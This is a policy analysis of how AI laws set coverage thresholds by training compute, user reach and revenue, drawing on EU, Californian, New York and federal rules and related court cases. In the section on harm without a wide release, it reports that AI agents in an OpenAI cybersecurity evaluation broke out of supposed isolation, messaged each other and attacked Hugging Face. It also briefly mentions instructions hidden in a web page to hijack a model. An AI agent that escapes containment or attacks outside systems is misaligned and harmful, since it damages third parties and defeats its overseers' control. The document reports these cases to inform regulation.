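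That advice is now outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, finds that developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of the released model. This total would include reinforcement learning, but it would still understate the effect of reinforcement learning if each of its operations adds more ability than an operation in pretraining.

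Computation at the time of use is harder to include. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. Each answer would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, which is expensive for a developer serving millions of customers but less of an obstacle for somebody who wants help with one cyberattack and needs far fewer answers. A threshold that must be settled before training cannot reliably include this computation, because the developer cannot know at that point how much of it later users will be willing to buy.

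### Nobody has settled what to count

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for its main pretraining run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate training data, 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^24 on abandoned runs. Whether the model exceeds 10^25 operations depends on which of these uses count.

| Rule | What counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Main pretraining run | 8 × 10^24 | No |
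| EU AI Act, recital 111 | Pretraining, generated data and later training | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | All of these, plus abandoned runs | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidance that lets developers exclude discarded branches of a project and computations they had to repeat. Casper and colleagues regard these exclusions as loopholes. They would count everything a project uses except open resources from other developers and work that only reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The second exception removes a reason for developers close to the threshold to skip safety work, but it also gives them a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised report that an auditor can check.

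Casper and colleagues' exception for open resources is practical, because the history of a downloaded model is often impossible to establish. But it means that a company starting from somebody else's powerful open model begins its compute count at zero. The most obvious way to exploit the exception is for a developer to publish its own half-finished model and then resume work on it. Casper and colleagues suggest preventing this by counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

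### Developers no longer publish the figures

Erben and colleagues write that, of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its computation. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of the others. Epoch AI does this from what it knows about a company's hardware and spending, or from a model's test scores. When it tried the second method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

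Claude Opus 4 poses a similar problem at the American threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic knows the real number, so the law can still work for an honest developer, but a dishonest one would be hard to catch. Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud providers' records and protecting whistleblowers, but they doubt that the AI Act gives the authorities a clear right to cloud customers' data. If a company trains in its own data centres, there is no outside provider whose records the authorities could request.

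### How many models exceed the thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none known to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's later list, which ends with models from mid-2025, has 33 at or above 10^25 and names another 22 that might be. Only one of the 33, Grok 3, can be placed above 10^26 with much confidence, at 4.6 × 10^26. According to Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 during 2025. Today's totals are almost certainly higher, but public evidence does not give an exact count.

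Epoch AI projected in a report of May 30, 2025 that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. It first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, hardware and training time. It then used the pattern since 2010 to estimate how many other models would fall at each distance behind that run.

| Models above 10^26 | Conservative scenario | Median | Aggressive scenario |
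|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These figures include only "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users, and they count later versions of a pretrained model as the same model. A regulator that counts each version separately would have more models to supervise. But the state laws apply to developers, and one developer may have many models, so the 235 models could come from far fewer companies.

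Raising the threshold helps only for a while. In the median projection, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than those above 10^26, but still number more than 100 by 2030. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. This gives only limited independent support, because its main source is also Epoch AI's data.

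Recent data give some reason to doubt the projections. The median scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, which would have taken it from Grok 3's level to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Developers may have put their money into other methods, which would make compute a worse measure of ability, or they may have trained larger models without saying so, which would make compute harder for outsiders to check.

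### What other criteria would have to add

The most serious gap in a training compute test is that it misses capable models trained with little compute, which developers can build through better algorithms, distillation or heavy computation at the time of use. Only a capability test would identify these models directly. Training compute is also a poor indicator of how many people depend on a model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with capability evaluations to catch capable low-compute models and with user numbers to catch widely used ones.

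A revenue or spending test could keep smaller companies exempt as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost around $17 million after four years, and a fixed compute threshold would gradually stop exempting smaller companies. Audited accounts would also give outsiders a figure to check when a developer keeps its training details private.

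User numbers and test results come too late to trigger rules that protect a model during training, so for that purpose they can supplement a compute threshold but not replace it. Annual research spending might be able to replace it, because a company knows last year's figure before it starts the next training run.

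## Deployment reach

A developer's deployment reach is the number of people or businesses that use its models, and there are four common ways to count it. *Registered users* are accounts. They are easy to count, but the total includes people who signed up and never came back, and leaves out anyone who uses a service without an account. *Monthly active users* are the distinct people who use a service at least once in a month, under a stated counting rule. *Business customers* are companies with access to the model, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to it. The fourth count covers the people who use those customers' products, many of whom have never heard of the developer.

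Even a single service's measured reach depends heavily on how its users are counted. On the European Commission's list of very large online services, LinkedIn has 45.2 million logged-in monthly users in the EU and 132.5 million logged-out visits. These figures do not show how many people made the visits.

### One developer with three customers

Suppose a developer has no app of its own and sells access to its model to a bank, a retailer and a phone company. Each uses the model to run an assistant with 20 million monthly users.

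| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Business customers | 3 |
| Distinct people, if all three assistants have the same users | 20 million |
| Distinct people, if 10 million use all three and everyone else uses only one | 40 million |
| The three companies' totals added together | 60 million |

The developer knows the first number and can get the last by asking its customers. To count distinct people, the three companies would have to compare their customer lists, which means sharing personal data about tens of millions of people. The result also depends on whether "user" means every customer or only those who open the assistant. If each company has 20 million customers but only one in ten opens the assistant, the second definition gives a total of at most 6 million.

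The best way to count a developer's users depends on the harm being considered. If a developer supplies three companies and its servers fail, those three companies lose a service. If its model gives dangerous medical advice, the number of distinct people who might follow that advice matters more.

### What lawmakers have chosen to count

Two of the criteria for designation in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) concern reach. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" established in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

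The presumption in point (f) covers only reach, so passing 10,000 registered business users does not by itself mean that a model has systemic risk. The count is also a rough measure of reach because a two-person design studio counts as much as a national bank. A company that registered but never sent a request may count too, since the test is whether the model is available to a business.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal for company-level regulation, gave a much fuller counting rule in a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). The draft sets a threshold of 25 million monthly active users, averaged over the preceding twelve calendar months. A user is a distinct natural person in the United States who starts at least one authenticated (signed-in) session or API call with the developer's AI system in a month. The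 developer must add up users across its own and its affiliates' similar products, so it cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one chatbot into two brands. The draft also defines control of an affiliate, which California's act does not, and treats owning 25% of the voting interests as sufficient.

The twelve-month average prevents one unusual month from changing a company's status, but it also makes the rule slow to cover a new product that grows quickly. Suppose a new chatbot has 60 million American users from its first month. If the months before launch count as zero, the average reaches 25 million only after five months (5 × 60 million ÷ 12). The developer would then have 120 days to comply, so it could serve 60 million people for about nine months before its first duty took effect.

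An Illinois bill sets a much lower user threshold. House Bill 4705, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covers chatbots that hold humanlike conversations, are likely to be used by minors, and have at least a million monthly active users. It applies only if the company providing the chatbot and its affiliates together have at least $25 million in annual revenue. The bill does not define a monthly active user or say whether the million must be in Illinois.

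The bill also has a more serious drafting problem. It defines a child safety risk as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. A company that licenses another company's model and runs a companion app with 5 million users would have to publish a child protection plan, but on a literal reading its app would create no "child safety risk" for the plan to address. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no user threshold.

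The table applies these rules and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) to the developer with three customers. The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines. For each rule, the table assumes that all the users live where that rule applies.

| Rule | Threshold | What is counted | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII (f) | 10,000 | Registered business users | 3, so no presumption |
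| EU AI Act, Annex XIII (g) | None | Registered end-users | None of its own; unclear whether its customers' users count |
| Ball's draft | 25 million, twelve-month average | Distinct people who start a signed-in session or API call | Unclear |
| Illinois HB 4705 | 1 million a month | Users of one chatbot | All three assistants could pass, but the developer provides none of them |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million, six-month average | People and businesses that use one service | No service of its own; each customer's has 20 million |

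Ball's rule is unclear here because a person using the bank's assistant signs in to the bank, and the bank's server makes the API call. A strict reading would count none of these people, and a generous one would count up to 60 million. The draft would let the Federal Trade Commission settle such questions by prescribing how to measure. None of the five tests clearly counts the people a developer reaches through other companies, although a model with no famous product of its own can affect a large part of the population this way.

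### The EU's 45 million threshold

The DSA is the main working example of a reach threshold. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU falls in the law's strictest tier and must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society and pay for independent audits. The European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that 45 million is about 10% of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust the number if the population rises or falls by 5% from its 2020 level, but the population had grown by only 2.7 million, too little to require a change.

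The threshold represents a share of the population, so it should stay useful longer than a compute threshold. A service used by a tenth of the population remains important even when training a model becomes ten times cheaper. Ordinary AI products may pass 45 million users as more people adopt them, but this would reflect a real increase in their reach.

Each provider must publish its own count every six months. The European Commission notes on its list that it has not necessarily accepted the methods behind these figures. Access Now's *VLOPs or flops* compared the declared numbers with companies' marketing and financial reports, and accused several companies of deflating them to avoid the stricter duties. Some of the gap could come from different definitions, since advertisers and regulators need different information. However, a company that can choose its method has an incentive to choose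 the one that gives the lowest count.

The DSA defines recipients broadly. A person does not need an account, and Mondaq's *European Commission publishes guidance on DSA requirement to publish user numbers* confirms that business users and advertisers count as well as consumers. DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* adds that someone who opens a page on a platform and leaves at once also counts. If an AI law used this approach, a search engine that puts an AI-written summary above its results would have to count everyone who saw the summary. Under Ball's rule, people who saw it without signing in would not count.

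The DSA mostly excludes indirect reach. According to Prighter's *Recital 77*, which reproduces the law's text, a platform should not count people who come across its content only incidentally, through another company's search results. The exclusion is reasonable for platforms because the search engine has its own duties. It would be harder to justify for AI models, since a business that licenses a model from a developer usually cannot inspect or correct it.

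### How ChatGPT came under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI publishes a count of monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported that the count rose from 11.2 million at the end of October 2024 to an average of 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed an average of 120.4 million, well above the threshold.

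The Commission designated ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, at least ten months later. By contrast, the shopping site Shein reported 108 million recipients in February 2024, and the Commission put it in the strictest tier two months later. Shein's designation was faster because nobody doubted that it was an online platform. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) describes the legal question about ChatGPT as whether a service that composes answers, instead of returning a list of links, is an "online search engine", and argues that it is.

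The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, reasoning that it responds to questions partly by searching the web and is therefore a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the EU's separate Digital Markets Act, which deals with market power, does not cover the company.

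The Commission based the designation on 159.1 million monthly users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a later average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026. The later figure covers only people who used the search feature, so ChatGPT's total reach in the EU is probably larger. The Commission treated WhatsApp similarly in January 2026. Private messaging is traditionally exempt from some of the DSA's rules, but Creatives Unite's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform under DSA* explains that the designation relied on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature that broadcasts posts to many people.

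A user threshold applies only to the kinds of service that the law names. For example, a companion chatbot with 50 million users in the EU might be neither a search engine nor a platform if it never searches the web and does not publish its users' content. It would then escape the strictest tier, despite the risk that lonely people become dependent on it. In its 2025 report, the Commission judged the 45 million threshold well calibrated, but accepted that generative AI might require it to revisit the legal categories in its next evaluation, due in November 2027.

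### Zalando and the problem of an uncertain count

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part of the business makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million users when it designated Zalando in 2023. The company replied that only about 30 million should count, a figure it based on the outside sellers' share of its sales by value.

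The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen information from outside sellers. The site often showed the same product page whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size or similar detail. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million users as exposed to outside sellers' information.

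Applied to AI, this reasoning would give developers a strong incentive to keep good records. If a phone maker built a model into its keyboard and could not say who had used it, a regulator could count every owner of the phone. That would stop a company from benefiting from its poor records, but it could greatly overstate the model's reach.

Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice. Brandstätter (2025) reports that Zalando calls the definition of active recipients "severely flawed", and Retail Insight Network reports that the company accuses the lower court of making companies prove that they should not have been designated. The European Commission now lists Zalando with 74.5 million monthly users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for outside sellers' content, and the second number alone would be far below the threshold.

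The General Court decided a similar dispute on October 14, 2026, about the adult site Stripchat. Its owner, Technius, had removed duplicate visitors and then deducted 49%, the share of visits in which someone viewed only one page, which reduced its count from about 62 million people to about 31 million. The Commission rejected the deduction because the figure for unique visitors already excluded people who were barely active. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the court upheld the rejection because the Commission could reject a company's method if it gave sufficient reasons.

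Technius later recalculated the figure for the same months as about 37 million. Of the three estimates for the site over that period, only the highest was above 45 million. The DSA allows the Commission to set an official counting method, but the Commission has not done so. In May 2025, it ended Stripchat's designation after finding that the site had fallen below the threshold.

Amazon challenged the 45 million threshold itself and lost in November 2025. The court held that the figure was within the legislature's discretion and neither arbitrary nor manifestly unsuitable, according to Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA*. European courts have so far accepted a round number as a measure of reach. A legislature that wants to avoid disputes like Zalando's should put the counting method in the law, as Ball's draft partly does.

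### Harms that grow with the number of users

For some harms, the expected number of victims is the number of users multiplied by the rate of harm. Suppose a chatbot's behaviour seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month, for example by encouraging a teenager to self-harm. That is 10 people a month if the chatbot has a million users, and about 1,600 if it has 159 million. Each user faces the same risk in both cases, but a regulator has far more reason to act when the service is larger.

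A high user threshold is a poor way to protect children, because a small app designed for them may have a much higher rate of harm. Ball's draft therefore covers any developer of a language model designed primarily for children, however few users it has.

A model's persuasive influence also depends largely on how many people it reaches. A chatbot that sways one user in a thousand needs 50 million users to change 50,000 votes. But one customer could have a model write thousands of social media posts, and the developer's user count would not include the people who read them. A model could also do great damage by persuading a single person, such as a general or a central banker.

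Economic dependence is related to reach, but what people use a model for can matter more than how many people use it. Two hundred hospitals that rely on one model to decide which emergency patients to see first would suffer more from a failure than 20 million people who use it for recipes. This is a reason to count business customers separately, as the EU AI Act does, and to ask what the largest ones do with the model.

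Wide use also makes one fault appear in many places at once. If twenty banks license the same model, a mistake in it may cause all of them to wrongly block the same payments at the same time, and customers cannot avoid the problem by switching between those banks. If each bank used a different model, the mistake would affect only one bank's customers. The attacker in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, who hides instructions in a web page, can likewise succeed with one trick against every product built on the model.

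### Harm without a wide release

The chance that a model helps somebody build a weapon depends on reach in a more limited way. Suppose one person in 10 million has both the will and the basic skills to misuse it. If the users are a random sample of the population, the chance that they include at least one such person is about 10% with a million users and 99% with 45 million. Adding another 400 million users hardly changes that probability, although it raises the expected number of such people. The random-sample assumption also overstates how well reach predicts this risk, because someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the most useful model, even an obscure one.

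An AI system can cause harm even if it has no users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. (An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, often with software tools.) METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Because these agents were running in a test, a count of their users would have been zero.

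A company-wide reach threshold would still have covered OpenAI, but only because ChatGPT has so many users. A laboratory with equally capable agents and no public product could cause the same breach without being covered.

Claude Mythos Preview raises the same problem before any harm has occurred. Anthropic restricted access to it in 2026 instead of releasing it to the public. METR estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure. A release to several hundred organisations would be far below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users, and even further below a threshold of 25 or 45 million individuals.

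Restricting access to a dangerous model is usually responsible and reduces some risks, but it does not protect the weights from theft or prevent accidents inside the company. A law that based the security duties for each model on its number of users would impose none for models that a developer considered too dangerous to release.

The two American proposals already make this distinction. Ball's draft uses research spending to decide which developers have duties on catastrophic risk, and HB 4705 uses compute and revenue. Both use user numbers only for duties that mainly concern minors.

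### Open-weight downloads and automated users

The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads from its own page, but the count is a poor measure of reach. A hospital group might download a model once and use it to answer 50,000 patients. A software company's testing system might download the same file 200 times a day, which adds 6,000 downloads a month but no new users.

The rules above work badly for models that people can download. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers do not sign in to the developer's system, so the developer's user count under Ball's draft could be zero even if the model were the most widely used in the country. The EU AI Act counts only registered business users toward its threshold of 10,000, and a developer that allows downloads without registration may have none. A regulator could estimate use from surveys or from cloud companies that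 host the model, but the estimate would probably be too uncertain to determine whether a company has legal duties.

Automated agents create the opposite problem, because a few people can generate a great deal of activity. The DSA allows providers to exclude bots from their user counts if they can do so without additional tracking of individuals. Ball counts only natural persons, so someone who runs a thousand agents counts as one user. This suits a law about children or emotional dependence, which protects human users, but is less suited to fraud or cyberattacks, where a thousand agents may do as much harm as a thousand criminals.

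Counting each agent separately would not solve this, because a developer can divide one task among ten agents or give it all to one. A regulator could measure the number of requests or the computation used to answer them, which would be harder to alter by relabelling. However, a library that used a model to catalogue ten million newspaper pages would seem to have enormous reach, even if its only users were three archivists.

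## Revenue and research spending

Lawmakers can also measure a developer's size by its finances, which companies already have to record. Four amounts come up in AI bills. *Total revenue* is everything a company earns from sales in a year, whether or not the sales involve AI, and legislatures use it as a proxy for the ability to pay for compliance. *AI revenue* is the part that comes from AI products, so it indicates commercial scale. *Training cost* is what a developer spends to produce one model and, much like training compute, is a proxy for that model's capability. *Research spending* is everything a company spends on developing AI over a period, including failed experiments and models it never releases. It comes closest to measuring a company's ambition to build advanced models.

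The four can give very different results for the same company, as these invented examples show.

| Company | Total revenue | AI revenue | Cost of training its largest model | Yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer with a small AI team | $40 billion | $50 million | $2 million | $80 million |
| Company selling an app built on another developer's model | $600 million | $600 million | None | $40 million |
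| Established laboratory | $2 billion | $2 billion | $400 million | $3 billion |
| New laboratory with no product | None | None | $150 million | $1.5 billion |

A threshold of $500 million in total revenue, used alone, would cover the retailer, the app company and the older laboratory, but not the new laboratory. Counting only AI revenue would exclude the retailer but still cover the app company. A test based on $100 million in training costs or $1 billion in research spending would cover only the two laboratories. Adding California's compute test to a revenue threshold would exclude the retailer and the app company, but the new laboratory's revenue would still be too low for it to be covered.

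Revenue is not even a very good guide to which developers can afford to comply. The established laboratory spends at least $1 billion a year more than it earns. The new one may have several billion dollars of investors' money and could easily hire a compliance team.

### Where the $100 million and $500 million figures came from

| Rule | Financial test |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Model cost over $100 million to train |
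| California SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Over $100 million in annual revenue |
| California SB 53, as enacted | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | Over $100 million in compute cost for one model |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Over $5 million in compute cost for one model and $100 million in total |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California |
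| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |

SB 1047 used cost both in its $100 million test and in its penalties, which were capped at 10% of the cost of a model's computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Its successor, SB 53, started with only a compute test. The revenue test came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to its analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the committee wanted to spare smaller start-ups and to respond to doubts in the California Report about relying on compute. The committee read the report selectively, since the report also cautioned against company-level tests.

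The $100 million threshold matched one that Anthropic had published nine days earlier in a proposal for a transparency law. Anthropic's sales were already far above that amount, so the threshold would not have exempted it. The committee cited no estimate of compliance costs when it explained the threshold. Its amendments also deleted a finding that 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers". That finding relied on compute as evidence of wealth, which the revenue test measured more directly.

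By September the threshold was $500 million. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It does not explain why the legislature chose $500 million.

The September version raised the revenue threshold, which exempted more companies from the expensive duties, but it was stricter in one respect. Under the July version, a developer below the threshold had no duties, however much compute it used. The September version required any developer with a model above 10^26 operations to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, whatever its revenue.

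Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still objected. They told the committee that coverage should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, because small companies can also build dangerous models. Their members include large technology companies that the revenue test still covers, so the groups had a commercial reason to oppose exempting smaller rivals. Anthropic supported the bill, including the exemption. It also had a stake, since it already published much of what the bill required and the law would hold its large competitors to similar practices.

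New York also settled on $500 million in revenue, but it started with a test based on compute cost. In the bill the State Senate first considered, a frontier model needed both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost. The legislature later applied the $100 million threshold to the company instead of the model. According to Cooley, this version counted a developer as large once it had spent more than $100 million on compute in total and more than $5 million on any one frontier model. Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act* that the governor signed this version in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to replace the cost test with $500 million in revenue. They made the change in March 2026.

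The governor wanted more specific obligations, and Morrison Foerster notes that matching California may make compliance easier for developers that operate in both states. These publicly given reasons had little to do with whether revenue is a better indicator of danger than compute cost. There was also political pressure, and *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement on the New York State Senate's website, says the sponsors faced "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". The switch to revenue matters most for developers that have spent heavily and sold little. A company with $150 million in compute costs for frontier models and $50 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the text the governor signed, but under the amended act it has only the lighter duties.

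A June 2026 draft in Congress copied the $500 million revenue test, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte and other House members proposed a month later, keeps the 10^26 definition but sorts frontier developers mainly by what they spend on AI. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, told The Ripon Advance that this would limit the bill to a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone. In September the bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan.

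### Andreessen Horowitz's case for revenue

The fullest argument for revenue comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit financially if the law exempted them. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) begins with the difficulty of working out what a model cost. Often one company does the initial training and another refines the result. If the first spent $40 million and the second $10 million, the second company's model could count as having cost either $10 million or $50 million.

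By one estimate, as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. At that share, a $100 million threshold that counts only the final run would cover only projects costing about $1 billion or more in total. A threshold that counts all development spending could cover a project with a $10 million final run.

Their most striking example is a small model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's open models on a million worked answers from its own, stronger model. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000. The research needed to produce the answers very likely cost millions of dollars, and the total comes closer to $1 billion if it includes all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research on the models involved. The $1,000 figure is plausible, because at Heim and Koessler's prices and by the standard formula for training compute, it would pay for training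 on a million answers averaging up to about 3,400 tokens each.

This is a good argument against a cost test with no accounting rules, but Casper and colleagues propose rules that would settle the first example. The second company would count $10 million if it had downloaded the first company's model for free, and would add whatever it paid if it had bought access. They also point out that cost can capture things compute does not. Data written by people is expensive but takes no computation, and a developer that buys the outputs of another company's model may not know how much computation produced them but has an invoice showing the price.

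Appenzeller and Perault's objection to compute thresholds is weaker. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb". He argues that the leading AI chip performs about a thousand times as many operations a second as its equivalent ten years ago, and that a hobbyist will eventually be able to cross the threshold at home. But at the 4 × 10^15 operations a second he gives for today's chip, a single chip would take almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. The price of computation matters more than the speed of one chip. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every two years, which is a factor of 32 over a decade. Fixed compute thresholds become outdated, but much more slowly than his comparison implies.

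One argument for using revenue as a criterion is that a company earns it only once a product has succeeded in the market, when the company can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue suits the approach of Appenzeller and Perault, who think the law should regulate how people use AI and not how it is developed. But it is a poor criterion for duties to protect a model's weights during training or to prevent accidents in internal tests, because both can matter before the developer has sold anything. Appenzeller mentions teams of a few doctoral students who raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. He argues that such teams should be exempt, but they are equally a reason to expect that a revenue test will miss some developers of powerful models.

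The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the choice to use revenue. Appenzeller and Perault warn that a low threshold would still catch start-ups, since a company can have substantial sales and even larger training costs. They criticise Colorado's proposed $5 million threshold and suggest looking at those in other bills, including one of $100 billion. A $100 billion threshold would have exempted Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, which ended 2025 with a run rate (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $9 billion.

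a16z also has a caveat about revenue itself. One company with few employees reached a run rate of $500 million after about 15 months, and the firm complains that California's law would put such a company in the same category as Google and Microsoft. This overstates the law's reach, because the company would also need to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The law also counts revenue earned over a calendar year, not the run rate. If the company's monthly sales rose in a straight line from zero, it would have earned only about $310 million in those 15 months. But it would probably pass $500 million in its next full year while still having a small staff, so the caveat is fair for any start-up that trains its own frontier model.

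### Chilson's criticism of California's exemption

*More on SB 53* is by Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation of new technology. He declares no commercial interest in the bill in his post. He calls the exemption illogical but is not asking the legislature to extend the heavier duties to small developers, because he thinks the bill's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size.

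He adds that California counts revenue from the whole company, including sales unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and manufacturers. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would immediately face the heaviest duties, so they have a reason to license one instead.

Chilson concedes that nearly all of these companies would license a model anyway, because training one is expensive. The law probably changes few of these decisions. A bank that can spend at least $70 million on computation for one training run, plus more on staff and experiments, is unlikely to abandon the project because it has to write a safety framework.

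Chilson thinks the bill's author added the exemption to build a coalition, and advises companies not to rely on it. The legislature also left room for later changes. A start-up planning several years ahead should therefore expect the exemption to shrink, which makes it a weaker incentive to enter the market.

### Whether companies would stay below the threshold

Chilson also worries that companies will limit their growth to avoid the duties, and mentions France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. At that size a company must, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied the effects in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

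Without a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Garicano and colleagues used an economic model in which better-managed firms grow larger. Some firms that would otherwise have had somewhat more than 50 employees stopped at 49, while much more productive ones grew past the threshold and paid the cost. The researchers used the excess of firms below the threshold and the shortage above it to estimate that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not adjust fully, and 1.3% if they could.

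The study is good evidence that companies respond to thresholds, but the size of the effect probably does not carry over to frontier AI developers. The French cost acted like a tax on every worker, whereas the cost of writing and publishing a safety framework is mostly fixed, so it matters less as a company grows. AI developers can also grow much faster than a typical French firm. Suppose a developer with $490 million in revenue could save $10 million a year by staying exempt. If its sales would otherwise grow ninefold, as Anthropic's run rate did in 2025, it would give up about $3.9 billion in sales. If they would otherwise grow by only 5%, it would give up about $15 million in sales, and the profit on those sales might well be less than the $10 million saved.

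A mature, slow-growing company might deliberately stay below the $500 million threshold, but few companies that train frontier models are mature and slow-growing. Researchers also could not detect this effect the way Garicano and colleagues did, because there are so few frontier developers that two companies just below the threshold might be there by chance.

Changing the timing of sales is a more realistic way to stay exempt. A developer expecting revenue of $505 million could arrange for a $10 million contract to start in January instead of December and remain exempt for another year. It would lose almost nothing by waiting. Accounting rules normally require a company to record revenue when it delivers a service, so changing the invoice date would not be enough, but the developer could still deliver the service later.

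### The delay from counting the preceding calendar year

California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in February does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. A company that finishes the year slightly below $500 million stays exempt for all of the next year, however quickly it grows.

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025. This is growth of about 20% a month and implies revenue of roughly $3.6 billion for the year. If the company had grown at the same rate in 2024, its revenue that year would have been about $400 million. The next table shows when different $500 million tests would have applied to a company with this growth pattern and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the tests had been law.

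| Revenue counted | Company passes $500 million | Heavier duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, checked continuously | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Previous twelve months, checked on the first of each month | February 2025 | March 1, 2025 |
| Preceding calendar year | During 2025 | January 1, 2026 |

Under the calendar-year test, the company would still have been exempt on the last day of 2025, when its run rate was 18 times the threshold. The test would have first covered the company ten months later than the rolling test, and almost sixteen months after its run rate passed $500 million.

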